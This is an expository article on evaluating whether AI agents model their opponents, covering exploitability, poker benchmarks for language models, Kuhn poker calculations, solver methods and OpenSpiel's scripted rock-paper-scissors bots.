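# Measuring opponent modelling in AI agents with scripted, exploitable opponents

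## Why opponent modelling does not show against an equilibrium opponent

Opponent modelling means using a particular opponent's observed behaviour to estimate how they play, and choosing one's own actions based on that estimate. A poker player does this when she notices that an opponent folds to most large bets and so bluffs him more often. Programs have done the same for decades. Loki, a poker program from 1998, combined hand-written betting rules with opponent modelling (Li, Wang and Huang, *PokerSkill*, 2026). Researchers now want to know whether language models, the general-purpose text systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, do it too.

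An agent gains nothing by modelling an opponent that plays a game-theoretic equilibrium, so evaluators cannot tell from a match against one whether the agent models its opponents. To test for this skill, they instead write opponents with known weaknesses. These scripted opponents, or bots, are programs that follow a rule of play the evaluator knows but the agent does not.

### Strategies, equilibrium and exploitability

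In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) represents such a game by a matrix $A$: when player 1 picks row $i$ and player 2 picks column $j$, player 1 receives $A_{ij}$ and player 2 receives $-A_{ij}$. For rock-paper-scissors, with one point for a win, the matrix of player 1's payoffs is:

| Player 1 \ Player 2 | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
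|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A mixed strategy is a list of probabilities, one for each action, from which the player draws afresh every round. If player 1 uses the mixed strategy $x$ and player 2 uses $y$, player 1 earns on average

$$u(x,y) = x^\top A\,y = \sum_{i,j} x_i A_{ij}\, y_j .$$

A best response to $y$ is a strategy $x$ that maximizes $u(x,y)$. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) describes an opponent who, over 100 rounds, plays rock 25 times, paper 60 times and scissors 15 times. If those frequencies are the opponent's true probabilities, scissors earns 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35 a round, paper earns 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10, and rock loses 0.45, so the best response is to play scissors every time.

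An equilibrium is a pair of strategies $(x^*, y^*)$ in which each is a best response to the other. In a zero-sum game this comes to

$$u(x, y^*) \;\le\; u(x^*, y^*) \;\le\; u(x^*, y) \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } y .$$

The number in the middle is the game value, $v$, which is what player 1 earns on average when both sides play equilibrium strategies. The right-hand inequality means that a player who uses $x^*$ earns at least $v$ on average against any opponent. A two-player zero-sum game may have several equilibria, but they all have the same value and their strategies are interchangeable, so we can speak of one player's equilibrium strategy without mentioning the other's. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) notes that rock-paper-scissors has a single equilibrium, in which both players choose each action with probability one third. The value of the game is zero.

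Exploitability is the price of leaving equilibrium, if the opponent takes full advantage:

$$\varepsilon(x) = v - \min_{y} u(x,y) .$$

A player who always plays rock loses a point every round to an opponent who always plays paper, so the exploitability of always playing rock is 1. The 25/60/15 player's exploitability is 0.35, and the uniform mixture's is 0.

### Rock-paper-scissors against a uniform opponent

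If the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, each of the agent's actions wins, ties and loses a third of the time each, so its expected payoff is (1 + 0 − 1)/3 = 0. A mixed strategy earns a weighted average of these payoffs, which is also 0. The opponent's next draw is independent of earlier rounds, so the agent's next action has an expected payoff of zero however it uses the history.

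So an agent that always plays rock scores 0 on average, and so does one that tracks the opponent for hundreds of rounds and correctly concludes that its choices are uniform. An agent with a false theory, such as that paper tends to follow two rocks, also averages 0. Their scores in an actual match will differ only by luck. The standard deviation of the total over 300 rounds is about 14 points.

Like the score, the record of moves cannot show whether an agent has modelled a uniform opponent. Every action is a best response to such an opponent, so even a perfect model gives the agent no reason to prefer one action to another, and any sequence of moves is compatible with having that model. If the agent also plays uniformly, it may have studied the opponent and found nothing to exploit, or it may play that way against everybody.

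Equilibrium play also has a drawback for the player who uses it. It guarantees that the player will not lose in expectation, but in this game it also guarantees that they will not win. *Networks of Influence Diagrams* (2014) reports that when many players played repeated rock-paper-scissors against each other, those who kept to the equilibrium ranked in the middle because they broke even with everyone.

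### Why poker scores differ all the same

Rock-paper-scissors is unusual in that no action is a mistake against an equilibrium opponent. Adding a fourth option, forfeit, which loses a point to any of the other three, would not change the equilibrium. But an agent that forfeited one round in ten would lose an average of 0.1 points a round against an equilibrium opponent. Poker has many such options, such as folding the best possible hand or calling a large bet with a hand that cannot win. *Student of Games* (2021) describes equilibrium play as perfect defence because it does not lose on average to anyone and can win when the opponent errs.

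The loss against an equilibrium opponent breaks down action by action:

$$v - u(x,y^*) = \sum_i x_i \,\bigl(v - (Ay^*)_i\bigr).$$

The term in brackets is the loss, relative to $v$, from playing action $i$ against the equilibrium strategy $y^*$. It is never negative, because no action earns more than $v$ against $y^*$. The score therefore measures how sound the agent's play is, based on how often it picks actions that earn less than $v$ and how much less they earn. Knowledge of the opponent cannot earn the agent anything extra. The best possible result is a loss of zero, which an agent can reach by playing an equilibrium strategy worked out before the first hand, without observing the opponent.

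Against an equilibrium opponent, a poker player still has to estimate the hidden cards from the betting, which is easy to confuse with opponent modelling. The right estimate comes from applying Bayes' rule to the equilibrium strategy. *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) calls this estimate the equilibrium posterior and computes it for several small games. The calculation treats the strategy as known and infers only the cards, whereas opponent modelling infers the strategy itself.

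In a game as large as poker, real programs only approximate equilibrium, so an agent can still exploit them slightly. The most it can win beyond the game value is the opponent's exploitability. If that is close to zero, even a perfect model of the opponent would gain the agent almost nothing beyond the game value.

### The GTO Wizard Benchmark

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, March 2026) introduced a public test of this kind. GTO Wizard runs a learning platform for poker players. "GTO" stands for "game-theory optimal", the players' term for equilibrium play. The company's program, GTO Wizard AI, learned by playing hundreds of millions of hands against itself, and computes an approximate equilibrium strategy as each hand unfolds. In 2022 it beat Slumbot, the 2018 champion of the Annual Computer Poker Competition, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands over 150,000 hands.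 The big blind, the usual unit for poker results, is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand. Provost and colleagues put a strong professional's win rate at around 5 big blinds per 100 hands.

The game is heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em. Two players each hold two private cards, share five community cards that appear in stages, and may bet any amount up to all their chips. Their stacks reset to 200 big blinds before every hand. They swap seats each hand, so the game value, averaged over the seats, is zero. Each language model played 5,000 hands without a calculator or other tools, and a method named AIVAT corrects the scores for luck.

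The prompt described the model's opponent as a solver meant to approximate a Nash equilibrium. It also included the model's cards, the community cards, the chips and the betting so far in the current hand, but no earlier hands. The model therefore had no record of past hands from which to infer its opponent's habits, and nothing to gain from doing so.

| Agent | Big blinds per 100 hands | Standard deviation |
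|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −16.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | −17.8 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.3, high reasoning | −18.2 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −22.3 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.1 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | −30.8 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −39.2 | 4.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −41.4 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | −57.5 | 6.9 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −60.0 | 7.7 |
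| GPT-4o | −60.9 | 7.6 |
| *Always folds* | −64.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, no reasoning | −107.9 | 9.1 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 | 13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −189.7 | 15.3 |
| *Always checks or calls* | −241.0 | 13.4 |
| *Plays at random* | −284.9 | 15.1 |
| *Always bets everything* | −380.6 | 2.2 |

Every model lost, and Grok 4 and GPT-4o did about as well as a program that folds every hand. Still, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.3 is large for less than three years of development. Part of the difference between models comes from basic errors that lose money against any opponent. GPT-5.3 misread its own cards in about 2% of hands, usually by mistaking offsuit cards for suited ones or the reverse, and GPT-4 sometimes got its hand completely wrong.

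Some other mistakes lose no money in this test. Provost and colleagues distinguish expected-value mistakes, where a player takes an action that equilibrium play never takes and that loses money even to a perfect opponent, from frequency mistakes, where a player takes an action that equilibrium play does use, but takes it too often or too seldom. In rock-paper-scissors every mistake is a frequency mistake. In their poker matches, GPT-5.3 re-raised before the community cards only with its very best hands, so an attentive opponent could have read a re-raise as a sign of strength and folded. GTO Wizard AI does not adjust to the player it faces, and Provost and colleagues say that their benchmark evaluates only expected-value mistakes. They hope to add opponent modelling to it, but GTO Wizard AI would then be doing the modelling, so the result would show how exploitable the language models are,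 not whether they can exploit an opponent themselves.

The mistakes that escape punishment can be very large, as Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, found in a game of matching pennies with unequal prizes. The row player wants to match the column player's choice, and in one version the prize for matching on the first option is eight times the base prize. Equilibrium still requires the row player to choose that option half the time. Six language models, with reasoning switched on, chose it in 95 to 99.7% of replies. Against a column player who keeps to the equilibrium this costs nothing, since both options then earn the row player 1.875 times the base prize. A column player who noticed the habit would always choose the other option and cut the row player to the base prize. (Foster's game is not zero-sum, but the indifference arises in the same way.)

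### Later results against the same opponent

Li and colleagues ran newer models against GTO Wizard AI in April and May 2026, for at least 5,000 hands each. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 lost 13.2 big blinds per 100 hands and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 17.0. They then added PokerSkill, a library of advice by expert players. A program selects the passages that fit the current hand and narrows the model's choice to reasonable actions. With PokerSkill, GPT-5.5's loss fell to 5.7 and Claude Opus 4.7's to 8.7. Claude Opus 4.6, which had lost 20.4 in the March results, lost 8.0.

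Li and colleagues ran a control with no language model, in which a program picked the first action that the same library allowed. The program lost 13.2 big blinds per 100 hands, exactly GPT-5.5's figure with the ordinary prompt. It applies the same rules to every opponent and learns nothing from one hand to the next, so a player can score −13.2 without modelling its opponents. Fixed advice about sound poker was enough to cut the language models' losses by about half or more.

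According to GTO Wizard's *AI Poker Leaderboard*, an undated web page, no major language model has beaten the company's program, GTO Wizard AI. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) ranks 28 more recent models at heads-up no-limit hold'em by Elo, a measure of relative strength. GPT-6 Astra is first at 439, GPT-5.6 Sol has 417 and GPT-5.5 has 412. These ratings do not show how many big blinds a model would win or lose against GTO Wizard AI.

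Giving the models a memory and a fallible opponent only partly solves the problem. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) points out that older computer poker competitions largely bypassed opponent modelling by treating each hand independently. In its matches, language models played each other in runs of 100 hands, with all earlier hands in view and both players' cards revealed after each hand. A model could therefore learn how its opponent played and perhaps profit from it. But nobody knows the opponent's exact strategy, so nobody can compute how much there was to win, and the winner may simply have made fewer errors.

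### A bot that plays too much scissors

The remedy is an opponent that errs in a way the evaluator has chosen. Take a bot that plays scissors 60% of the time and rock and paper 20% each. Rock beats it in 60% of rounds and loses in 20%, for an average of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Paper earns 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, and scissors earns 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. An agent that plays rock with probability $x_R$ and paper with probability $x_P$ therefore earns

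$$u = 0.4\,(x_R - x_P)$$

a round. The equilibrium strategy plays rock and paper equally often and earns 0, as it does against everyone in this game. The best response is to play rock every time, for 0.4.

Against a bot that overplays scissors, the score depends on whether the agent has found out what the bot does. Over 100 rounds, the best response makes 40 points on average and equilibrium play makes none. The standard deviation is about 8 points in either case, so luck will seldom make one look like the other. The agent's moves are also evidence of learning, since an agent that learns from the bot's play should play rock more often as it sees more scissors. Evaluators can calculate the agent's capture rate, which is its earnings as a share of the gap between equilibrium play and best response. Against an equilibrium opponent that gap is zero, so the capture rate is undefined.

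A score of 0.4 a round against one bot does not show that an agent models its opponent, because a program that always plays rock scores the same. That program would lose 0.4 a round to a bot that favoured paper as strongly as this one favours scissors, which is one reason to write several bots.

The same reversal appears in poker. Yuanheng Li (2026), in an undergraduate thesis at NYU Shanghai, built an agent that combines a near-equilibrium policy with a model of the opponent and shifts between safe and exploitative play. It failed to beat Slumbot, but a version of it won substantially more than Slumbot did against opponents that were clearly far from equilibrium. Someone who saw only the head-to-head match would have rated Slumbot the better player and missed the agent's ability to exploit opponents. However, *StratFormer* (2026) stresses that a best response can itself be highly exploitable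 if the model behind it is wrong, as when a player commits to rock and the opponent plays paper.

All of this assumes two players with opposed interests. With three or more players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees a fixed amount, because the others can depart from equilibrium in ways that hurt a player who keeps to it. Shared interests cause a different problem, because the players may follow different equilibria. For example, if two drivers must each pick a side of the road, both keeping left is one equilibrium and both keeping right is another, and they will crash if each follows a different one. Equilibrium play then has no single payoff to serve as a baseline for measuring what an agent gained by modelling the other player.

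## Choosing a game and computing what can be won

To calculate a capture rate, evaluators need two numbers for each bot. The ceiling is what a best response earns against the bot, and the equilibrium baseline is what a stated equilibrium strategy earns against it. Whether evaluators can compute these exactly depends mostly on the game.

### What makes a game suitable

The first requirement is a game that the evaluator can solve. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a poker program to exploit weak opponents and tested it on Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em, two miniature forms of poker small enough for exact calculation. They could therefore divide the program's earnings against each bot by the most that could be won against that bot. Against Kuhn bots that it had not met in training, the program's average earnings stayed almost flat as training went on, but its share of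 the possible winnings rose steadily. The program was improving against bots from which little could be won, so the improvement barely changed its average earnings.

The game also has to be short enough to repeat hundreds of times, and the bot's weakness has to come up often enough for the agent to notice it. This gets harder as the game grows. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) tests an agent against bots that deviate slightly from equilibrium at many decision points. The agent looks for these deviations and plays a restricted Nash response, a strategy that gives up some profit to limit its own exploitability. In standard Leduc, which has three card ranks, it detected 1 of 12 bots after 800 hands, 5 after 2,400 and 7 after 5,000. With five ranks, it detected 0, 1 and 4 after the same numbers of hands. Three other five-rank bots made isolated blunders worth 1.3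 to 1.4 chips a hand to a best response, but the agent gained nothing from them in 800 hands because it saw too few of the blunders.

Repeating a game helps only if the rounds differ, and a random deal or roll makes them differ. Kingston and colleagues included two games whose rules involve no chance events, Goofspiel and Dark Hex. When the opponent played the same way every time and the language model was set to give its most likely reply, the rounds were nearly identical.

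The agent must also be able to play the game. One of the models that Kingston and colleagues tested was the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo. In Leduc, it always made the same choice when it had the same options and seat, whatever its cards, partly because it was set to give its most likely reply. Its choices varied in Kuhn poker. If a model does not yet use its own cards, its low score in Leduc is weak evidence about opponent modelling.

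Finally, the gap between the equilibrium baseline and the ceiling should be wide, or luck will hide the difference. The gap depends on the bot as well as the game. Li and Huang used twelve partly trained equilibrium programs as opponents in a dice game where a player wins or loses one chip each round. A best response could win 0.48 chips a round more than the game value against the weakest program, but only 0.03 more against the strongest.

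### Five games compared

A common measure of a game's size is its number of information sets. An information set is all the situations that a player cannot tell apart when making a decision. In poker, for example, it includes every hand the opponent might hold.

| Game | Information sets, both players | Equilibrium | Best response to a bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | 2 | Exact, by hand | Exact, by hand |
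| Kuhn poker | 12 | Exact, by hand | Exact, by hand |
| Leduc hold'em | 288 (936 if suits count) | Very close, by computer | Exact, in milliseconds |
| Liar's Dice, one die each | 192 (three-sided) or 24,576 (six-sided) | Very close, by computer | Exact, by computer |
| Heads-up no-limit hold'em | More than 10^160 | Rough approximation | Exact only for very simple bots |

Rock-paper-scissors is the easiest game to run, but it has no hidden information, so a bot's only possible weaknesses are uneven move frequencies and patterns over time. Kuhn poker adds a hidden card, which makes bluffing possible. In Leduc poker, each player holds one card from a six-card deck with two cards of each rank. A shared card appears between two rounds of betting, and a pair beats a high card. The table gives two counts for Leduc because 936 treats the two cards of a rank as distinct and 288 does not. According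 to Li and Huang, a best response to strongly flawed Leduc bots wins between 0.7 and 3.5 chips a hand, with an ante of one chip.

In Liar's Dice, each player rolls a die in secret. The players then take turns making higher and higher bids, which are claims about the dice, until one of them challenges. Any subset of the possible bids, in rising order, can be the history of a round, so each extra bid doubles the number of information sets. A three-sided die allows 6 bids and gives 3 × 2^6 = 192 information sets, while a six-sided die allows 12 and gives 6 × 2^12 = 24,576. The game has an advantage over poker for studying an opponent because both dice are revealed at the end of every round, whereas a fold in poker usually leaves the cards hidden.

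In no-limit hold'em, a player in the last betting round could have seen any of about 56 billion different card sequences. Combined with the possible bet sizes, these produce too many situations for any computer to process.

Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and Liar's Dice have become the usual games for exact calculations. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) compared search programs in more than 400 games but measured exploitability by exact best response in these three. Evaluators who want a larger game that still has a known solution can add cards to Kuhn poker. *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (2021) gives an equilibrium for any number of cards, which was almost unexploitable in numerical checks with decks of up to 500.

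### Computing an equilibrium

For a game written as a payoff matrix $A$, a linear program finds player 1's equilibrium strategy $x$ and the game value $v$:

$$\max_{x,\,v}\; v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_i A_{ij} \ge v \;\text{ for every } j, \qquad \sum_i x_i = 1, \qquad x_i \ge 0 .$$

The first constraint requires $x$ to earn at least $v$ against each of the opponent's actions, and the program maximizes $v$. For rock-paper-scissors, the solution is the uniform mixture.

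A card game can also be written as a matrix, with a row for every complete plan of what to do at each information set. In Kuhn poker each player has six information sets with two actions at each, and so 64 plans, but in Leduc a player has more than 10^43. The standard remedy is to assign probabilities to sequences of the player's own actions instead of to complete plans, so that the linear program grows only linearly with the size of the game tree. Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025) point out in *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* that linear programming is still often impractically slow in large games.

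Most researchers therefore use counterfactual regret minimisation, or CFR, which improves two strategies by playing them against each other repeatedly. In each iteration $t$, it calculates a regret $r^t(I,a)$ for every action $a$ at every information set $I$. This is how much more the action would have earned than the player's current mixture, weighted by the probability that the deal and the opponent's play lead to $I$. A popular variant, CFR+, keeps a running total that never falls below zero:

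$$R^{t}(I,a) = \max\bigl\{0,\; R^{t-1}(I,a) + r^{t}(I,a)\bigr\} .$$

In the next iteration, the player chooses each action in proportion to its total, or uniformly if all the totals are zero. Suppose a player starts rock-paper-scissors with the uniform mixture and the opponent plays paper. Scissors would have earned 1 more than the mixture, paper the same and rock 1 less, so the totals are 1, 0 and 0 and the player switches to scissors. The opponent then adjusts. The strategies may keep swinging, but their average over all iterations approaches an equilibrium.

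The computed strategy is approximate, and evaluators can check it by calculating how much a best response wins against it. In the five games Kingston and colleagues used, the exploitability of the CFR+ strategy was at most 0.013% of the game's largest payoff.

### Computing a best response

Finding a best response is much easier than finding an equilibrium, because the bot's strategy is fixed. For the agent, the bot's choices are then just another source of chance, like the deal. A program can start at the ends of the game tree and work backwards, choosing the best action at each of the agent's information sets in a single pass:

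$$a^*(I) = \arg\max_a \sum_{h \in I} p(h)\, u(h,a) .$$

Here $h$ ranges over the situations the agent cannot tell apart, such as the different cards the bot may hold. The weight $p(h)$ is the probability that the deal and the bot's own choices lead to $h$, and $u(h,a)$ is what the agent earns on average if it takes action $a$ in $h$ and then plays the best response. On a single processor thread, Li and Huang needed about 3 milliseconds for such a pass in Leduc and 22 milliseconds in three-sided Liar's Dice.

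The program can compute the equilibrium baseline with the same walk by averaging over the equilibrium strategy's actions instead of choosing the best one. Both numbers are exact expected values because the program weights every possible deal and choice by its probability.

The solver and the matches must use the same rules. Li and Huang warn that some of their code defaulted to a three-rank deck, which made some equilibrium frequencies in the five-rank game wrong by up to 0.50. Kingston and colleagues avoided such mismatches by taking both the games and the solver from OpenSpiel, a public library.

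### Games too large for an exact answer

The game tree of no-limit hold'em is too large to search in full, so researchers look for a strategy that does well against the bot and measure what it earns. One method, local best response, uses the bot's known strategy at each decision to calculate how likely each hidden hand is, then picks the action that would earn the most if neither player bet again. Another is to train an exploiter, a program that plays many games against the frozen bot and uses reinforcement learning to increase its winnings. Milec and colleagues note that training an exploiter takes a lot of time for each new opponent.

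These methods give a lower bound on the most an agent can win, since no strategy earns more than the best response, and the bound can fall well short of that maximum. Milec and colleagues give an example from a tiny version of Battleships, in which each player hides one ship on a grid of four squares. The bot always leaves the top-left square until last, so an agent that hides its ship there wins every time, for a score of 1. A search that looked one or two of the bot's moves ahead, and assumed perfect play after that, scored only the game value of 0.25, so it did not exploit the bot at all. When the search looked three moves ahead, it scored 1.

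They found a similar problem in Leduc with a bot that never bets in the first round and plays quite differently in the second. A search that assumed perfect play beyond its horizon won 1 chip a hand, while one that used the bot's actual strategy beyond it won 4.2. If an evaluator had taken 1 as the ceiling, an agent that won 1 chip a hand would have seemed to exploit the bot fully. An underestimated ceiling makes the capture rate too high and can push it above 100%.

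Even in a huge game, it can be possible to know the most an agent can win from a very simple bot. If the bot folds every hand of two-player no-limit hold'em, the best response is to raise whenever it has not already folded. The agent then wins the bot's forced bet every hand. Because the players swap seats, that bet is one big blind in half the hands and half a big blind in the others, so the agent wins 75 big blinds per 100 hands.

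### Kuhn poker worked in full

The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Each player antes one chip and receives one card. The first player checks or bets one chip. After a bet, the second player folds or calls. After a check, the second player checks or bets one chip, and if there is a bet, the first player folds or calls. A player who folds loses one chip to the other. If nobody folds, the player with the higher card wins one chip from the other if there was no bet, and two if there was.

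The first player has a family of equilibrium strategies. *The Curvature Shadow* (2026) identifies each by $a$, the probability of betting with the jack, which can be anything from 0 to 1/3.

| Card | First player | Second player, after a bet | Second player, after a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Bets with probability $a$; otherwise checks and folds to a bet | Folds | Bets with probability 1/3 |
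| Queen | Checks; calls a bet with probability $a$ + 1/3 | Calls with probability 1/3 | Checks |
| King | Bets with probability 3$a$; otherwise checks and calls a bet | Calls | Bets |

If a player bets with the king three times as often as with the jack, an opponent holding the queen is indifferent between calling and folding. Calling loses 2 chips three times in four and wins 2 once in four, an average of −1, which is the same as folding. When both sides play the equilibrium, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand to the second, so the game's value averaged over the two seats is zero.

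The first of three example bots always bets or calls, whatever its card. The second always checks or folds. The third always bets or calls with the king and checks or folds with any other card. The table gives the agent's average payoff with each card against each bot, first for the best response and then for the equilibrium strategy.

| Agent's seat and card | Always bets or calls: best | Equilibrium | Always checks or folds: best | Equilibrium | Bets and calls only with the king: best | Equilibrium |
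|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, jack | −1 | −1 − $a$ | 1 | 2$a$ − 1 | −1/2 | −1 + $a$/2 |
| First, queen | 0 | −2/3 + $a$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1/6 − $a$/2 |
| First, king | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second, jack | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1/3 | 0 | −2/3 |
| Second, queen | 0 | −2/3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1/6 |
| Second, king | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Average** | **1/3** | **1/9** | **1** | **1/9 + $a$/3** | **1/4** | **0** |

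In the bottom row, the "best" figures are the ceilings and the "equilibrium" figures are the baselines.

Against the bot that always bets or calls, the best response never bluffs, folds the jack, and goes to a showdown with the queen and king. The bot bets with every card, so an agent holding the queen is equally likely to face the jack or the king. Calling with the queen therefore earns 0 on average, compared with −1 for folding. The equilibrium strategy loses money by folding the queen too often and, when $a$ is above zero, by bluffing with the jack.

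This case is also a good check on best-response code. The agent has to make the same choice with the queen whichever card the bot holds. A program that chose separately for each hidden card would call against the jack, fold against the king, and compute a ceiling of 1/2 instead of 1/3.

The best response to the bot that always checks or folds is to bet with any card, which wins the bot's ante every hand. The best response to the third bot includes bluffing with the jack in either seat. The bluff has no risk in the second seat, because the bot checks only when it doesn't have the king, and it will then fold to a bet.

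### What equilibrium play wins without modelling

The equilibrium strategy wins 1/9 of a chip per hand from the bot that always bets or calls, a third of the maximum possible, without adapting to the bot. The profit comes from the bot's actions that lose money even against an equilibrium player, such as calling with the jack. Ponsen, de Jong and Lanctot (2014), in *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling*, count seven actions in Kuhn poker that a player should never take. If the bot avoids all seven, an equilibrium strategy earns exactly the game value against it.

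The third bot never bluffs and never calls with the queen. An equilibrium player does each of these some of the time, so the bot's only mistake is how often it does them. The equilibrium strategy therefore earns nothing from it, and the agent has to depart from equilibrium play to win any of the 1/4 available.

The effect can be much larger in no-limit hold'em. In the GTO Wizard Benchmark, GTO Wizard's near-equilibrium program won 64.6 of a possible 75 big blinds per 100 hands from a program that always folds.

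Evaluators should therefore measure gains from the equilibrium baseline rather than from the game value. Li and Huang measure from the game value and list the equilibrium strategy's gain as zero "by construction". This is correct only for bots that lose nothing to equilibrium play, and some of their bots do lose to it because they fold the best possible hand. An agent can also beat the baseline without modelling its opponent, by playing a fixed strategy designed for a whole set of bots.

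### Several equilibria, several baselines

Against the bot that always checks or folds, the baseline depends on which equilibrium strategy the evaluator uses. It is 1/9 if the first player never bluffs with the jack and 2/9 if she does so a third of the time. All these strategies win the same amount on average against an equilibrium opponent, but bluffing more often wins more against a bot that folds. Against the other two bots, the effect of bluffing more often with the jack is cancelled by the effect of calling more often with the queen, so the bluffing frequency $a$ does not change the baseline.

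An agent that wins half a chip a hand from the folding bot has a capture rate of 44% against the lower baseline and 36% against the higher one. A worse problem with the lower baseline is that an agent would score 12.5% against it without any opponent modelling, by playing the equilibrium strategy with the most bluffing.

A solver normally returns one equilibrium, and two solvers may return different ones. Kingston and colleagues caution that their CFR+ strategy is only one of many possible references. An evaluator can identify the baseline in Kuhn poker by stating $a$, but no single number identifies it in Leduc, so the evaluator has to publish the strategy itself.

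## Writing opponents with known weaknesses

A bot's script gives the probability of each action in every situation the bot can meet. Evaluators can compute the ceiling and the equilibrium baseline from these probabilities, and they can change the probabilities to control what the agent has to discover. Most scripts in use fall into seven types.

| Kind of script | Example | What the agent has to notice |
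|---|---|---|
| Constant action | Plays paper every round | One repeated move |
| Biased frequencies | Plays rock half the time, paper and scissors a quarter each | Which move is most common |
| Fixed sequence | Repeats rock, rock, paper, scissors | The order of the moves |
| Reaction to the last move | Keeps its move after a win, changes it after a loss | How the bot's next move depends on the last round |
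| Poker archetype | Calls every bet with any card | A general habit, such as never folding |
| Isolated blunder | Folds the best hand to a bet, otherwise plays equilibrium | One wrong choice in one situation |
| Small deviations everywhere | Calls slightly too often at every decision | A slight excess across many decisions |

### The rock-paper-scissors bots in OpenSpiel

The largest documented set of such bots for rock-paper-scissors is in OpenSpiel, the public game library. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues describe the set's 43 bots in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Nearly all of them come from a programming contest that Darse Billings of the University of Alberta organised. In the newsgroup posts announcing the contest, *RoShamBo Programming Competition* (1999), Billings refused entries that played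 at random, because they could never win. He distinguished "optimal" play, which breaks even with everybody, from "maximal" play, which exploits an opponent's weaknesses but risks losing to someone who thinks further ahead. He added weak programs of his own so that maximal players would have weaknesses to exploit, and he told the entrants in advance.

A match lasted 1,000 rounds. Each program could see all the moves so far but not its opponent's name, and it kept no memory between matches. The OpenSpiel set has 25 of the entries, 18 of the weak programs (seed bots, which Billings called "dummy bots"), and the winner of a second contest.

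The table lists eleven of the seed bots. The ceilings follow from the rules, and the last column gives the most that any of the 43 bots won from each one, averaged over 1,000 matches. Both are in points per 1,000 rounds.

| Bot | Rule | Ceiling | Most that any bot won |
|---|---|---|---|
| RANDBOT | Chooses uniformly at random | 0 | 1 |
| ROCKBOT | Always plays rock | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| R226BOT | Plays rock 20%, paper 20%, scissors 60% | 400 | 400 |
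| ROTATEBOT | Plays rock, paper and scissors in turn | 1,000 | 998 |
| PIBOT | Follows a sequence derived from the digits of pi | 1,000 | 81 |
| TEXTBOT | Follows the text of the contest rules, converted to base 3 | 1,000 | 185 |
| DEBRUIJN81 | Follows De Bruijn sequences, in which all short patterns are equally common | 1,000 | 302 |
| SWITCHBOT | Never repeats its last move; picks either of the others | 500 | 497 |
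| SWITCHALOT | Repeats its last move 12% of the time; otherwise picks either of the others | 320 | 316 |
| COPYBOT | Plays the move that beats the opponent's last move | 1,000 | 997 |
| FREQBOT2 | Plays the move that beats the opponent's most frequent move | 1,000 | 999 |

Counting how often the bot plays each move is enough to beat ROCKBOT and R226BOT. This doesn't work against SWITCHBOT, which plays each move a third of the time in the long run, so an agent has to look at pairs of consecutive moves. After playing rock, SWITCHBOT plays paper or scissors, so scissors wins half the time and ties the other half.

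COPYBOT and FREQBOT2 are easy to misread because they react to the agent. An agent that always plays rock will see COPYBOT play paper every round and may take it for a bot that always plays paper. If the agent then switches to scissors, it wins once, but COPYBOT plays rock in the next round. To win every round, the agent has to infer that its own last move determines the bot's next one.

An opponent's weakness must be one that an agent can learn from the match, however much the agent could win by exploiting it. Somebody who knew PIBOT's sequence would win all 1,000 rounds, but the moves look nearly random to anyone else, and the most successful bot won only 81 points against it. A low capture rate against PIBOT would therefore be weak evidence about an agent's ability to model opponents.

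The contest entries are harder to use as test opponents because their weaknesses are not known in advance. Lanctot and colleagues estimated how much an opponent could win from each of the 43 bots by training reinforcement-learning programs against it. The trained programs won 420 points a match on average, compared with 316 for the best opponent among the bots themselves. The maximum an opponent could win may be higher than the trained programs achieved.

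### How Iocaine Powder and Greenberg predict moves

Dan Egnor's Iocaine Powder won the first contest by running several predictors at once. One counts the opponent's moves. Others find the last time the recent moves occurred in the same order and predict that the opponent will repeat the move it made next. Iocaine Powder does this with six lengths of history. It also has a predictor that guesses at random.

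A clever opponent may anticipate the program's reply to a prediction, so Iocaine Powder derives six strategies from each predictor. Suppose the predictor expects the opponent to play rock. The obvious reply is paper, but if the opponent expects paper and plays scissors, the program should play rock. If the opponent expects that too and plays paper, the program should play scissors. One more step leads back to paper, so there are only three replies to consider. The other three strategies come from applying the predictor to the program's own moves, to find what an opponent using the same method would expect.

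Iocaine Powder then plays whichever strategy would have done best so far. According to *Rock paper scissors algorithms*, a 2011 guide to writing such programs, it helps to include random play among the candidates. If an opponent outguesses all the other strategies, those strategies' scores become negative while the score for random play stays near zero, so the program switches to random play and stops losing.

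Andrzej Nagorko's Greenberg won the second contest with a similar design and better history matching. No other bot in the population beats Greenberg by more than 4 points per 1,000 rounds on average, or Iocaine Powder by more than about 5. Both bots are useful for testing whether an agent can avoid being exploited, but they have no known weakness for the agent to find.
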